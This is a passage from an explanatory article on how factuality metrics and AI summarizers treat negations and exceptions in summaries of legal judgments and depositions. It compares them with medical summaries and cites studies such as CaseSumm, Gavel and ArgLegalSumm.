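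If all those flags were right, a good metric should have scored the contradictory sentences near zero. MiniCheck's average would then have fallen from 0.84 to about 0.37 (0.84 × 0.44), close to the actual 0.40, so its drop could be mostly correct. The researchers reply that a negation spread over several sentences can look like a contradiction when software checks one sentence at a time. Nobody compared the negated summaries with the judgments by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was a mistake. The reworded summaries that Ramprasad and Wallace tested are better evidence that metrics penalize harmless negations, because at least their published example clearly keeps its meaning.

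Adding surrounding text also raised the AlignScore of the original legal summaries, from 0.36 when the metric compared their sentences with single sentences from the judgment to 0.64 when it included two more sentences on each side. This may be because a rule and its exception often appear in neighboring sentences.

### How law differs from medicine

No published study appears to count flipped negations in legal summaries separately. The clinical rates are not a substitute, because lawyers and physicians summarize different texts and check them in different ways.

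A judgment is an unusually good source because a faithful summary of its ruling is also true. If the court writes that it allows the appeal, the appeal has succeeded, whereas a medical record can be wrong about the patient. Testimony is closer to a consultation, because the meaning of a witness's "no" depends on the lawyer's question. But a lawyer summarizing a deposition (testimony under oath before a trial) has a word-for-word transcript with page and line numbers, while a physician checking a scribe's note may have only memory.

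Many judgments are also public, and a model may have been trained on them or on summaries of them. GPT-4's training data could have included the outcome of a famous Supreme Court case, so the results in *CaseSumm* may be too optimistic for new judgments. *Gavel* (2026) concentrates on cases filed in 2025 to reduce this problem. A model is much less likely to have been trained on a particular patient's private record.

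An attorney employed by the Supreme Court writes each syllabus, and the Justices approve it. An AI summary usually has no such review, so the lawyer who uses it has to check it. This lawyer may not have attended the deposition being summarized, whereas a physician signing a visit note was at the visit. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) uses nine depositions that average about 3,760 lines each. It describes a prototype that lists facts from the transcript and marks each as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. The "partly present" label would suit a rule summarized without its exception, but the researchers haven't tested whether the tool helps lawyers find errors. In a court case, the opposing lawyers also have a reason to look for misstatements, whereas nobody has a similar incentive to challenge a discharge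 summary.

Lawyers have clearer conventions about what belongs in a summary. A syllabus must give the facts, the history of the case, the legal question and the answer. *ArgLegalSumm* (2022) covers 1,049 Canadian cases in which issues, reasons and conclusions made up a small share of the judgments but most of the human-written summaries. A reader would quickly notice if the court's conclusion were missing, but a missing exception is harder to spot because no heading calls for it. *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022) acknowledges that preferences about what to include also differ. The importance of a detail can also depend on a dispute that hasn't happened yet. If the tenant in the invented case had never written to her landlord, the exception for written reports would not have affected her, but it could still decide another tenant's case.
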